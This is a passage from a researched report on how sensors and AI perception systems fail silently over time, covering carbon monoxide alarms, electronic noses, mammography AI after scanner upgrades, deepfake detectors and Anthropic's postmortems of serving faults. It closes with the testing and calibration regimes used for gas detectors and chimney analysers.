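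UL's final test also left out many alarms that had failed. It covered 45 alarms, and at least five others had been removed from the study after a fault or a recall. One of the five, an electrochemical alarm, had gradually lost its response. At 400 ppm, it sounded after 13 minutes in March 1999 but took 75 minutes in September 2002. The readings listed beside those times, presumably from its display, fell from 314 to 92 ppm. By July 1999 it had already stopped sounding at 70 ppm, although Moloney's summary mentions no failure to respond before September 2002.

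At least three of the failed alarms in the study signalled a fault or lost their power light, so their owners had a chance to notice the failure.

### Why the results differ

Sensor type accounts for some of the variation. HUD's *Carbon Monoxide* (2012), a review from the US housing department, describes three common types. Tin-oxide sensors work like those in electronic noses. Electrochemical sensors produce a current when carbon monoxide reacts at an electrode, and biomimetic sensors contain a gel that darkens when exposed to the gas. Three of UL's biomimetic alarms became more sensitive with age. At 100 ppm, they sounded after about 15 minutes in 1999 and after three to seven minutes in 2004. But alarms with the same type of sensor could also age differently. While one electrochemical alarm was failing, another barely changed, taking 83 minutes to sound at 70 ppm in 1999 and 82 minutes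 in 2004.

An alarm's result can also depend on the day of the test. At least five tin-oxide alarms that stayed silent at 100 ppm in October 1999 sounded at the next test, in March 2000. Most of the electrochemical alarms hardly changed that October, so the gas concentration was probably correct. A temporary condition such as humidity is a more likely cause than ageing. A survey that tests each alarm only once would count such lapses as failures.

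In the largest survey, conducted for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC (2024), interviewers went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 homes. Of these alarms, 9% did not work even after attempted repairs, and another 13% worked only after attention to the battery. These are not failure rates for carbon monoxide sensors, because 71% of the alarms detected only smoke. Among households where the interviewers tested a carbon monoxide alarm, 16% had none that worked.

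| | Ryan and Arnold | Moloney | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 30 carbon monoxide detectors | 70 carbon monoxide alarms, 45 at the last test | 1,314 alarms, 29% of them able to detect carbon monoxide |
| Where they came from | Homes | Manufacturers and shops, then UL staff | 985 homes across the country |
| Test | Exposure to carbon monoxide | Timed exposure to three concentrations, repeated for five years | Check during a home visit |
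| Main result | More than half mistimed; 40% silent at hazardous levels | "A few" early or late | 9% dead; another 13% needed battery work |

CPSC classed each alarm as working or not. Each visit, including the interview, took about an hour, so it can't have included the standard test at 70 ppm, in which an alarm may take up to four hours to sound. An alarm that had become slow or insensitive could so have counted as working. The sample may also be too favourable, because only 6.9% of attempts to contact a household led to an interview, and people who let a stranger inspect their alarms may look after them better than most.

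Even so, 16% of the households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one that failed the first test. Only 6% of households with a carbon monoxide alarm tested it monthly, as CPSC recommends, and 24% never tested it.

The effect of age is harder to establish. Ryan told the *Columbus Dispatch* that older units seemed more likely to fail, but he did not know their exact ages, and a new unit bought as a replacement also missed the lowest concentration. In CPSC's survey of alarms dating from 1988 to 2023, only half the households correctly gave the age of every alarm tested. Manufacturers recommend replacing alarms every five to seven years, but HUD listed how long they can stay in use as a major unanswered question.

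Some alarms perform badly from the start. BuildingGreen's *Report Reveals CO Detector Failures* describes a 2002 study of more than 70 alarms on the market, in which only three of ten brands performed well. In Britain, according to Hunt, eight of ten alarms failed some part of the national standard's tests, though all but one eventually sounded. But in 2012, CPSC found that alarms then on sale in the United States did well in tests of sensitivity and display accuracy. Most of the detectors in Ryan and Arnold's study were probably made before the American standard changed in August 2009, so their failure rate may be too high for alarms sold since.

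### Eight years with one electronic nose

*On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* (Kiselev, Sysoev and colleagues, 2018) reports on an electronic nose kept in an ordinary room at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The instrument distinguished the smell of a felt pen from lighter gas for more than eight years, starting in April 2009. By comparison, Romain and colleagues' work on outdoor odour sources lasted three years. The Karlsruhe team never replaced the sensor chip, a tin-oxide film divided into 38 segments that each act as a sensor, and recorded no case of the instrument misclassifying one smell as the other.

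The nose kept retraining itself. Whenever it recognised one of the two smells, the software added the new readings to its training data and removed the oldest, keeping six exposures for each smell. Learning from its own answers exposed the nose to the risks described earlier, but the method worked here partly because the smells were so different that the team could make each category's boundary five times wider than usual without overlap.

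The perfect record also leaves out some possible failures. The nose could label a sample "other" or "error", and Kiselev and colleagues did not count these labels as mistakes. They acknowledge that some exposures to the pen or the lighter may have received one of these labels.

Using the stored data, they checked whether the retraining had been necessary. A fixed model trained on 35 exposures from April to September 2009 correctly classified an average of only 48% of the readings from three exposures to a lighter in March 2010. Adding one of the three to the training data raised the score on the other two to 80% or 100%, depending on which one they added. Drift may not have caused the low score, since the lighter was probably new and the gas more concentrated. By the second quarter of 2010, the training data covered a year of varied samples and were enough to recognise every later exposure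 up to September 2013, so further retraining was unnecessary, at least for this easy task.

Kiselev and colleagues conclude that changes in the surrounding air disturb recognition more than sensor ageing does. In a separate experiment on meat and honey, one sensor's resistance jumped from 0.8 to about 1.25 megohms on a day when someone opened a window. The nose could tell fresh meat from meat left for 24 hours at room temperature, but after a six-week pause the team had to add a few new measurements before it again recognised all the later samples. It could also tell apart honeys from two regions, but its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, for honeys harvested in the same area at different times.

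Their conclusion about ageing may not apply to other arrays. All 38 segments belong to a single film, so they tend to drift together, and dividing each reading by the array's median removes much of the shared change. Separately made sensors, such as those in the San Diego array, can drift in ways this correction does not remove. The team also saw no sign of poisoning, but poisoning could be a bigger problem in a kitchen or at a landfill site.

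### Electronic noses outdoors

Outdoor electronic noses must detect fainter smells in more variable air. Boeker published a widely noted critique of the field in 2014. Reimringer, Schultealbert and Conrad (2022) report in *Applicability of Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems* that many earlier applications had produced erroneous results. Eusebio, Capelli and Sironi (2016) say in *Electronic Nose Testing Procedure for the Definition of Minimum Performance Requirements* that Boeker thoroughly explained the causes, including weak sensitivity, interference from humidity and temperature, drift and inadequate validation.

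Published trials may make electronic noses look better than they are, because companies have little reason to publish the trials that led them to abandon a product. Kiselev and colleagues say that noses often do well in tests just after training and then deteriorate, and that doubts about reliability have ended several research and production programmes.

Eusebio and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano, responded to the criticism by proposing minimum requirements for noses that monitor odours where people live. They tested two commercial instruments, each with six metal-oxide sensors, on three things:

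- whether the response stays the same when humidity and temperature change
- how faint an odour the instrument can detect
- how accurately it classifies the odours it detects

The instruments had features that address some of Boeker's points. They adjusted the humidity of each sample and used a known gas at constant concentration as the baseline instead of clean air. Using this gas also helps to correct drift. The team chose five pure compounds, including ethanol and hydrogen sulphide, so that other laboratories could repeat the tests.

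Passing such a test would show that a nose works on prepared samples that day, but not how long its learned categories stay accurate outdoors. In the landfill trial by Bax and colleagues, a classifier lost much of its accuracy within two years.

Reimringer and colleagues, who work for a German sensor company, took their instruments to a wastewater plant. They measured odours in odour units per cubic metre, the number of times the air has to be diluted before a human panel can only just smell it. In the laboratory, a prototype detected samples from the plant at 5 units but identified their source only at 50 units or more.

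At the plant, people rated the strength of the odour every ten seconds, and the team trained a classifier to sort the sensor readings into neutral, significant and strong. A model trained in summer improved when the team added data from late autumn and winter. But they chose the test intervals at random from the same recordings, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work the following year.

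A second trial had a problem with its reference samples. The team diluted odorous air from the source with local background air and presented the bagged mixtures to 12 instruments at a wastewater plant and in an urban area. The sensors responded very differently to bagged background air and the surrounding air, although neither should have contained the target odour. A classifier trained on these samples could have learned to recognise bagged air instead of the odour, much as classifiers trained on the wind-tunnel data learned to identify when a recording was made. The team suspected an error in collecting or preparing the samples, and the problem did not recur in a follow-up project.

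The three sampling campaigns in the failed trial cost more than €75,000, which undercuts the sensors' main attraction, their low price. A European committee has drafted a procedure for testing whether such instruments perform as their makers state, using at least nine pairs of odorous and background samples. Better testing partly answers Boeker's criticism, but the instruments do not yet have a long record of accurate outdoor use. As of 2022, German rules still accepted only human assessors for official odour measurements, however well a sensor system performed.

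## AI perception tested on later data and observed in service

An AI model with fixed weights can start to fail because its scanner or camera, the world it records, or the software that runs it has changed. One of the clearest recorded cases began with a routine upgrade to X-ray machines.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms, and the service recalls her for more tests if the readers suspect cancer. AI could replace one of the readers. Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial program, Mia, on mammograms of 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold.

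At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from this model of X-ray machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it was still good at ranking women with cancer above women without it, but the threshold was too low. Mia's maker used part of the data to set a higher one.

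When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at the new threshold, they also found that it had jumped suddenly on four of the five machines. Metadata in the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new.

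The machines received the upgrade at different times, so a change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. The human readers' results would not have revealed the problem, because the first reader's monthly recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout. Mia's scores did not indicate uncertainty either. The upgrade raised them towards "cancer" for many healthy women.

With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%.

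The test used old images, so no woman was recalled because of Mia. The upgrades had taken place by early 2019, and the results appeared in 2023. A clinic using Mia would probably have noticed much sooner, because three times as many women would have needed appointments.

### The same machine model in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar shift in Google's mammography system. In stored images from five English services, the system recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those X-rayed on the Selenia Dimensions. This is a rise of about 70%, though the paper's discussion describes it as a doubling.

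They then connected the system to two London screening services for about two months, starting in late 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds using data from around 2016. Cancer diagnoses would take too long to arrive, so they planned to check the recall rate after about two weeks. By then, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

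The team raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who now recalled 4.7% at each service. The second service still missed it by a wide margin. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become more selective since 2016.

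The system ranked cases about as well in the live trial as on the stored images, with an AUC of 0.98 in both. But the live trial included only 73 cancers, too few to rule out a modest decline.

Other hospitals could easily have the same problem. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and X-ray doses. The audit did not measure the effect on AI. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a dataset of roughly 40,000 mammography studies that covers these versions unevenly. A single software combination on the older Hologic model produced 46% of the studies. Only 1.8% came from version 1.7 of the Selenia Dimensions software and 2.5% from version 1.8, the versions before and after the Scottish upgrade.

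### Training on the past and testing on the future

The scenes a camera photographs change over time, even if the camera doesn't. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) introduced an early large benchmark for this problem. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions and can then match new images to descriptions. The benchmark labels a huge set of such pairs from the web with their collection dates, so researchers can train a model on earlier data and test it on later data. Models that kept training on old and new data together performed about as well as models retrained from scratch each time, with 2.7 times less computing.

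Researchers have applied the same idea to detectors of AI-made images, whose targets change every few months. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date. A detector trains on images from older generators and is then tested on images from newer ones. Many other benchmarks test detectors on generators missing from the training data but ignore release dates, so a detector could do well by recognising images from generators older than the ones it trained on.

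### Detectors of AI-made media

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected images, video and audio that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or on a free checking site used by journalists. They tested nine widely used open-source detectors on this collection and compared the results with those on the detectors' original test data:

| Detector | Medium | AUC, original test data | AUC, media from 2024 |
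|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| StyleFlow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Most of these detectors were little better than guessing on the newer media. The image detector UFD caught 99.9% of the fakes only because it called almost everything fake, while NPR caught just 29%. The paper's summary says performance on video fell by 50% on average, but the figures in the table work out at about 41%.

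New generators explain only part of the loss. People tend to flag media that are hard to judge, so the collection was more difficult than a typical academic test set. It also contained features that were rare in the detectors' training data, such as text printed over images. The evidence that new generators mattered is stronger for video. Two of the detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. After further training on part of the collection, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

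Commercial detectors did much better. The best reached an AUC of 0.90 for images, 0.79 for video and 0.93 for audio. The audio figure may be too high, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

A study of posts on X separates the effect of time more clearly. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that users' fact-checking notes had helped to identify as AI-made. They added an equal number of real images from the same years that people had posted with misleading captions. They then ran detectors with fixed weights on all of them. These are the shares of AI-made images that four of the systems caught:

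| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 (general model) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61% | 46% |

False alarms on real images changed little. By late 2025, RINE's overall accuracy was 54%, where a coin flip would score 50%.

The true detection rates may be even lower, because the collection included only AI-made images that somebody had recognised as AI-made, and the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be recognised. Gemma 3 also had an unfair advantage, because the team had used it to help label the images. The labels were imperfect, although they matched a manual check for 91% of the AI-made images.

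A platform could not have noticed this decline from its detector's output alone. If it reviewed only the images the detector flagged, it would have seen about as many false alarms as before. Measuring the missed fakes required a labelled collection covering three years.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor warning of failure. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector sold by their own company, BitMind. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for clean media but much less accurate for heavily altered or recompressed files, which are common on social media.

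They also compared successive versions of the detector on generators missing from the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video, so an outdated training set accounted for a good part of the older version's errors. On the images Chandra and colleagues collected, the April 2026 version reached an AUC of 0.915, slightly above the best commercial result. But the commercial detectors dated from December 2024, so BitMind's had the advantage of being over a year newer.

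### Detectors that lost less

Some newer detectors have coped much better with new generators. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, present a detector called SaySee, which they built without training on any AI-made images. It uses an existing model that represents both images and text as points in the same space. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

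1. Subtract the point for the text "a real image" from the point for "an AI-generated image". This gives a direction, w.
2. Measure how far a new image's point, z, lies along w.
3. Subtract b(z), an estimate of how much the image's file format, type and subject have shifted its score.

The score is therefore

s = z · w − b(z)

The full version averages the direction over many pairs of descriptions. The last step resembles drift correction in an electronic nose. Xu and colleagues saved the same real photographs in 133 combinations of size and file format and recorded how each combination changed the score, much as an engineer measures a known gas under different conditions.

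They compared SaySee, running on two different underlying models (PE and MoE-ViE), with SimplicityPrevails, the best existing detector in their tests. SimplicityPrevails had trained on images from one early generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage:

| Release date of generator | Generators | SimplicityPrevails | SaySee (PE) | SaySee (MoE-ViE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
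| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| 2023 | 6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| 2026 | 5 | 78.8 | 92.4 | 95.0 |

SaySee might have benefited if its underlying models had been trained on images from recent generators. Xu and colleagues checked this for PE by looking only at generators released after it. SaySee still averaged 94.1 on these, compared with 85.5 for SimplicityPrevails.

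SaySee would be less steady in use than its AUC suggests. With MoE-ViE and a fixed threshold, it caught 96.9% of AI-made images in standard benchmarks but only 76.5% in collections from the latest generators. It correctly classified 98.5% of the real images in those newer collections, so almost all the added errors were missed fakes. In the hardest collection, which consisted mostly of text layouts, it caught only 17.8% of AI-made images. Xu and colleagues attribute this low rate to the text layouts and to the processing that half of the images had gone through. The newest generators were not the main cause, because SaySee caught far more of the same generators' images in other collections.

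*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports similar stability for another new detector, FOX. Its AUC was 96.1 across 33 generators and 93.4 on the 14 newest. Because the 33 include those 14, the drop from the older generators to the newest was larger, from about 98 to 93. Among the detectors retrained on the same data for comparison, SPAI did no worse on the newest generators, but its AUC was only about 82 throughout.

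*LLMTrace* (2025) tested detectors of AI-written text and found that one did better on text from newer language models, with its F1 score rising by about 0.11 for each later year of release. This was probably because its training data contained plenty of text from recent models and little from the small, older ones. A detector's performance depends on how far new material differs from its training data, and the release date is only a rough guide to that difference.

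### Concept probes when the images change

Several image detectors are linear probes, which, as described earlier, read a concept from a model's internal activity using a weighted sum. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained a probe on each of five vision models with frozen weights to distinguish human paintings from images made by two older AI generators. They then tested the probes on 10,000 images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without changing the thresholds.

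| Vision model | AI-made images caught, old generators | AI-made images caught, new generator | False alarms, old test | False alarms, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 8.2% |

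When the CLIP probe flagged an image in the new test as fake, it was right 99.7% of the time, but it missed more than 40% of the fakes. Someone who checked only the flagged images would have concluded that it was working almost perfectly. The steady false-alarm rate is unsurprising, because the human paintings in both tests came from the same source and only the fakes had changed.

The probes' stated probabilities spread out and moved towards "human". The probes became less confident in the right answer for some images and confidently labelled others "human". The effect also varied by artistic style. On average, the five probes detected 76% of fake Japanese woodblock prints and 34% of fake realist paintings.

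The CLIP probe's AUC on the new generator was still 0.966. As in the mammography cases, the ranking remained more reliable than the threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed images. But the operator would need labelled images from the new generator to choose one.

Thakur and colleagues tested only one new generator. They also wrote its prompts differently from those for the older generators, so the prompts may have caused some of the loss.

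A probe can also fail because of the file format. Xu and colleagues trained probes on a standard dataset in which every real image is a JPEG and every AI-made image is a PNG. Their probe on features from PE had an average AUC of 96.4% when real and AI-made test images shared a format, but the AUC fell to 57.5% with the least favourable combination of formats. The probe had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression, much as the classifiers trained on the wind-tunnel recordings had learned the date.

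Fine-tuning the vision models on the same data made this worse. At the default threshold, the two fine-tuned detectors caught only 1.2% and 7.8% of AI-made images saved as JPEG files. Their AUC was still 98.5% or higher on the benchmark that their training images came from, so testing on that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

Probes on language models can similarly miss cases when the topic or wording changes, as Tsatsos found when he applied his threshold to a separate set of toxic prompts.

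### Faults in the software that runs a model

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights and inputs stay the same. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025. It concerns Claude, a language service, so it is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. It is useful here because the company published dates and explained why its tests missed the faults.

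The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received poor answers repeatedly.

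The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third fault began with rounding. To choose the next token, the software calculates a probability for each candidate and picks one at random from the most likely. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The change exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

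Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers could not have revealed the routing fault, just as a test on stored images cannot reveal a faulty scanner.

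Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming.

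| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days or more |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Likeliest token lost | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
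| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The deletion fault was a silent failure that passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. The instruction to keep answers short had also passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The reduction in reasoning was not a silent failure, because it was deliberate and Anthropic told users about it. In both years, user complaints started the investigation.

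People usually can't tell when an AI has misread their mammogram, so a screening service can't rely on complaints the way Claude's developers can, whose users can often recognise a bad answer.

Planned updates to a model can also change its output, for better or worse. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that approved commercial mammography systems receive regular updates. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a comparison in which the newer version gave its highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening. There was no such change for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

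### Failures that nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can report a silent failure before discovering it. Both mammography problems came to light because the AI recalled too many women. The opposite shift would have lowered the recall rate, which a busy clinic might welcome. The missed cancers might not be found until a woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening, normally three years later.

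A short check would probably not reveal such a loss. Before the London team adjusted the AI system's thresholds, the system had read the mammograms of 3,678 women. At the trial's overall rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly 29 of them would have had a cancer that screening could find. If the AI had caught 80% of these cancers instead of 90%, it would have missed about three more, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

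The cases also come from organisations that kept good records and chose to publish them. The Scottish researchers had three years of images, human readings for comparison, and files that recorded the software version. An operator without such records could have had the same failure and never known. These reports therefore give no basis for estimating how often deployed AI fails silently.

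## How working instruments are checked, and how well the checks do

Industries that depend on gas measurements check their instruments at set times instead of relying on the sensors to reveal their own faults. They test an instrument on a sample of known composition or compare its readings with those of a more accurate instrument. Large sets of records support some of these routines. Others are officially recommended or legally required, but there is little published evidence of how many failures they catch.

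### Function tests for portable gas detectors

Workers who enter tanks and manholes often carry a portable gas detector. In clean air, a working sensor reads zero, and so does a dead one. OSHA's *Calibrating and Testing Direct-Reading Monitors* (2024), a bulletin from the US workplace safety regulator, describes three ways to check a detector with gas:

1. **Function test (bump test).** The operator passes gas over the sensors at a concentration high enough to set off every alarm. This confirms that gas can reach the sensors and that the alarms work, but it doesn't measure accuracy.
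2. **Calibration check.** The operator compares the reading with the concentration printed on the cylinder. Makers typically accept a difference of 10–20%.
3. **Full calibration.** The operator adjusts the reading to match a certified gas.

The bulletin adopts the advice of the equipment makers' trade association to do a function test or calibration check before each day's use. A detector that fails needs a full calibration, and if it fails that too, the employer should take it out of service. The advice is not legally binding, and the bulletin does not report how many failures daily testing catches.

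A gas detector's self-test can't replace a test with gas. Industrial Scientific, a manufacturer, states that the self-test on one of its detectors checks the memory, battery and alarms but not the sensor. The test button on a household carbon monoxide alarm doesn't check the sensor either.

The largest record of function tests comes from the same company. Wagner (2009), in *Why Bump Testing Saves Lives*, analysed 4.7 million tests of more than 27,000 detectors at over 1,100 sites. About 0.3% of tests failed when customers tested daily, and about twice that share failed when they tested every 20 days.

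Wagner presents this as proof that detectors need daily tests, but the figures don't show that clearly. If detectors broke at a steady rate, tests after 20 days would find about 20 times as many failures as tests after one day, but they found only about twice as many. A straight line through the two rates suggests that about 0.28% of tests fail however recent the last test was, and that only about 0.016% of detectors, or one in 6,000, break each day. Some of the constant 0.28% may come from faulty tests, such as those with an empty cylinder, or from detectors never properly repaired. Customers with harsher sites may also test more often. The company sells automatic test stations, so it had an interest in concluding that detectors need daily tests.

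*Evaluation of Low-Cost Hydrogen Sulfide Monitors for Use in Livestock Production* (Beswick-Honn, Peters and Anthony, 2017) provides independent evidence from cheap detectors that their makers advertised as needing little or no maintenance. Pig farmers can use these to warn of hydrogen sulphide, which manure releases when stirred or pumped and which can kill within a few breaths. The team exposed four models to concentrations below 10 ppm in a chamber over 18 weeks, roughly matching a year's dose in a pig barn, and tested them with 20 ppm between exposures.

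One model, the Altair, failed to sound its high alarm in nine of these tests and gave no other sign of a fault. A second Altair, which the team had left untested until late in the experiment, also failed. Another model, the BW Clip, failed once and recovered at the next test. Two units of each model are too few to rank the brands, but the experiment shows that a function test can expose a failure that the user would otherwise miss.

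It also shows what a function test can miss. A third model, the Pac 3500, read 3.4 ppm too low on average, almost from the day the team switched it on. A detector that reads 16.6 ppm in 20 ppm of gas would still set off an alarm set at 15 ppm, so it would pass a function test, and only a calibration check would reveal the error.

Function tests can also miss two effects of the poisoning described earlier. A catalytic bead can gradually lose its spare catalyst, and a tin-dioxide sensor can lose its response to gases other than the test gas. Testing with the gas the sensor is meant to detect reveals the second effect but not the first.

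Cost is also an obstacle to testing. Each farm detector cost less than $250, but the gas and regulator needed to test it cost at least $200, and the gas expires within 18 months.

Large industrial sites also test their fixed detectors. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, collects the results from oil and gas companies. In 2025, 73 facilities ran an average of 238 gas detector tests each, about 17,000 in total. The average failure rate was 0.5%, up from 0.3% the year before but below the industry norm of 1%. Ten facilities exceeded the norm, though a facility that runs few tests can do so by chance. One facility in the 2024 figures ran only 13 tests, so a single failure would mean a rate of almost 8%.

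The Norwegian record and Wagner's both show that function tests regularly find detectors that don't respond properly, but not how many accidents the tests prevented. Wagner describes one accident that a test might have averted. Workers in a refinery control room smelled gas, but an incorrectly calibrated portable detector showed none. As they left, one of them ignited an explosion that wrecked the room.

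### Two sensors, or a better instrument next door

A second sensor of the same kind gives a continuous check between tests. Industrial Scientific's *New Bump Test Recommendation* (2013) compares detectors with one and two sensors for the same gas. With a function test every 30 days, the company expects one failure per 286 days of use for a single sensor and one per 21,320 days for a pair, about 75 times as long.

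This is a big improvement, but smaller than two independent sensors would achieve. If each sensor is out of action on one day in 286, and the failures are unrelated, both will be out of action on about one day in 82,000 (286 × 286). The company's figure is nearly four times that rate. One likely reason is that the sensors share a casing, so the same mud, shock or vapour can disable both.

PurpleAir monitors, which many households use to measure smoke and dust, each contain two laser particle counters of the same type, and users can discard readings when the two disagree. This catches a dirty or failing counter, although with only two counters the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. It can't catch an error that both counters share, such as counting swollen droplets in damp air as larger particles.

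An operator needs a different and better instrument to catch shared errors. In co-location, the operator places a cheap sensor beside an official monitoring station and compares the two records. *The long and winding road of CEN/TC264/WG41 developing a standard* (van Harreveld, 2021) reports that a European working group was designing a validation method of this kind for air-quality sensors. A comparison covers only the air and weather present while the two instruments were together. A sensor that agreed with a roadside station in summer may be inaccurate next to a wood stove in winter, and any drift after the sensor leaves the station will go unnoticed until it returns.

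### The European standard for chimney emissions

Power stations and waste incinerators in Europe have to measure what leaves their chimneys, and the standard EN 14181 sets out how operators must check the analysers. *Monitoring stack emissions* (2025), the statutory guidance for England, describes four stages:

1. **Before purchase.** The operator chooses an analyser that has passed certification tests over a suitable range of concentrations.
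2. **After installation.** An accredited laboratory measures the chimney gas beside the analyser using a standard reference method. It takes at least 15 pairs of measurements over at least three days and fits a calibration line to them. The operator must have this repeated at least every five years, and after any repair or change of fuel that affects the calibration.
3. **In routine use.** The operator regularly checks the analyser's zero reading and its "span" reading, which is its response to a known high concentration, and plots both on a control chart. This is a running record of reference-sample results with limits that trigger action when a result crosses them.
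4. **Every year.** The laboratory returns and typically takes five more pairs of measurements. If the calibration line no longer fits, it must repeat the full comparison from stage 2.

The routine checks and the yearly comparison catch different faults. A weekly check with bottled gas quickly reveals when an analyser has lost sensitivity. But bottled gas lacks some of the substances in chimney gas, so the check can't reveal whether one of them is distorting the reading. If the operator feeds the bottled gas straight into the analyser, the check also misses any leak in the sampling line. The yearly comparison uses real chimney gas and can catch both problems, but a fault that begins just after one visit may last until the next. Pollution Solutions Online's *Revision to the Quality Assurance Standard of Automated Measuring Systems EN14181* explains that the yearly comparison allows more scatter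 than the original one, but also tests whether the readings have shifted, on average, from the calibration line.

The comparison works poorly at very clean plants. If all 15 measurements are close to zero, the slope of the line is hard to estimate. For gases, the guidance lets laboratories add measurements of bottled samples at higher concentrations. They can't do this for dust, because no reference material reproduces how an analyser responds to a given concentration of it. If the laboratory can't calibrate a dust analyser, the guidance treats its output only as an indication.

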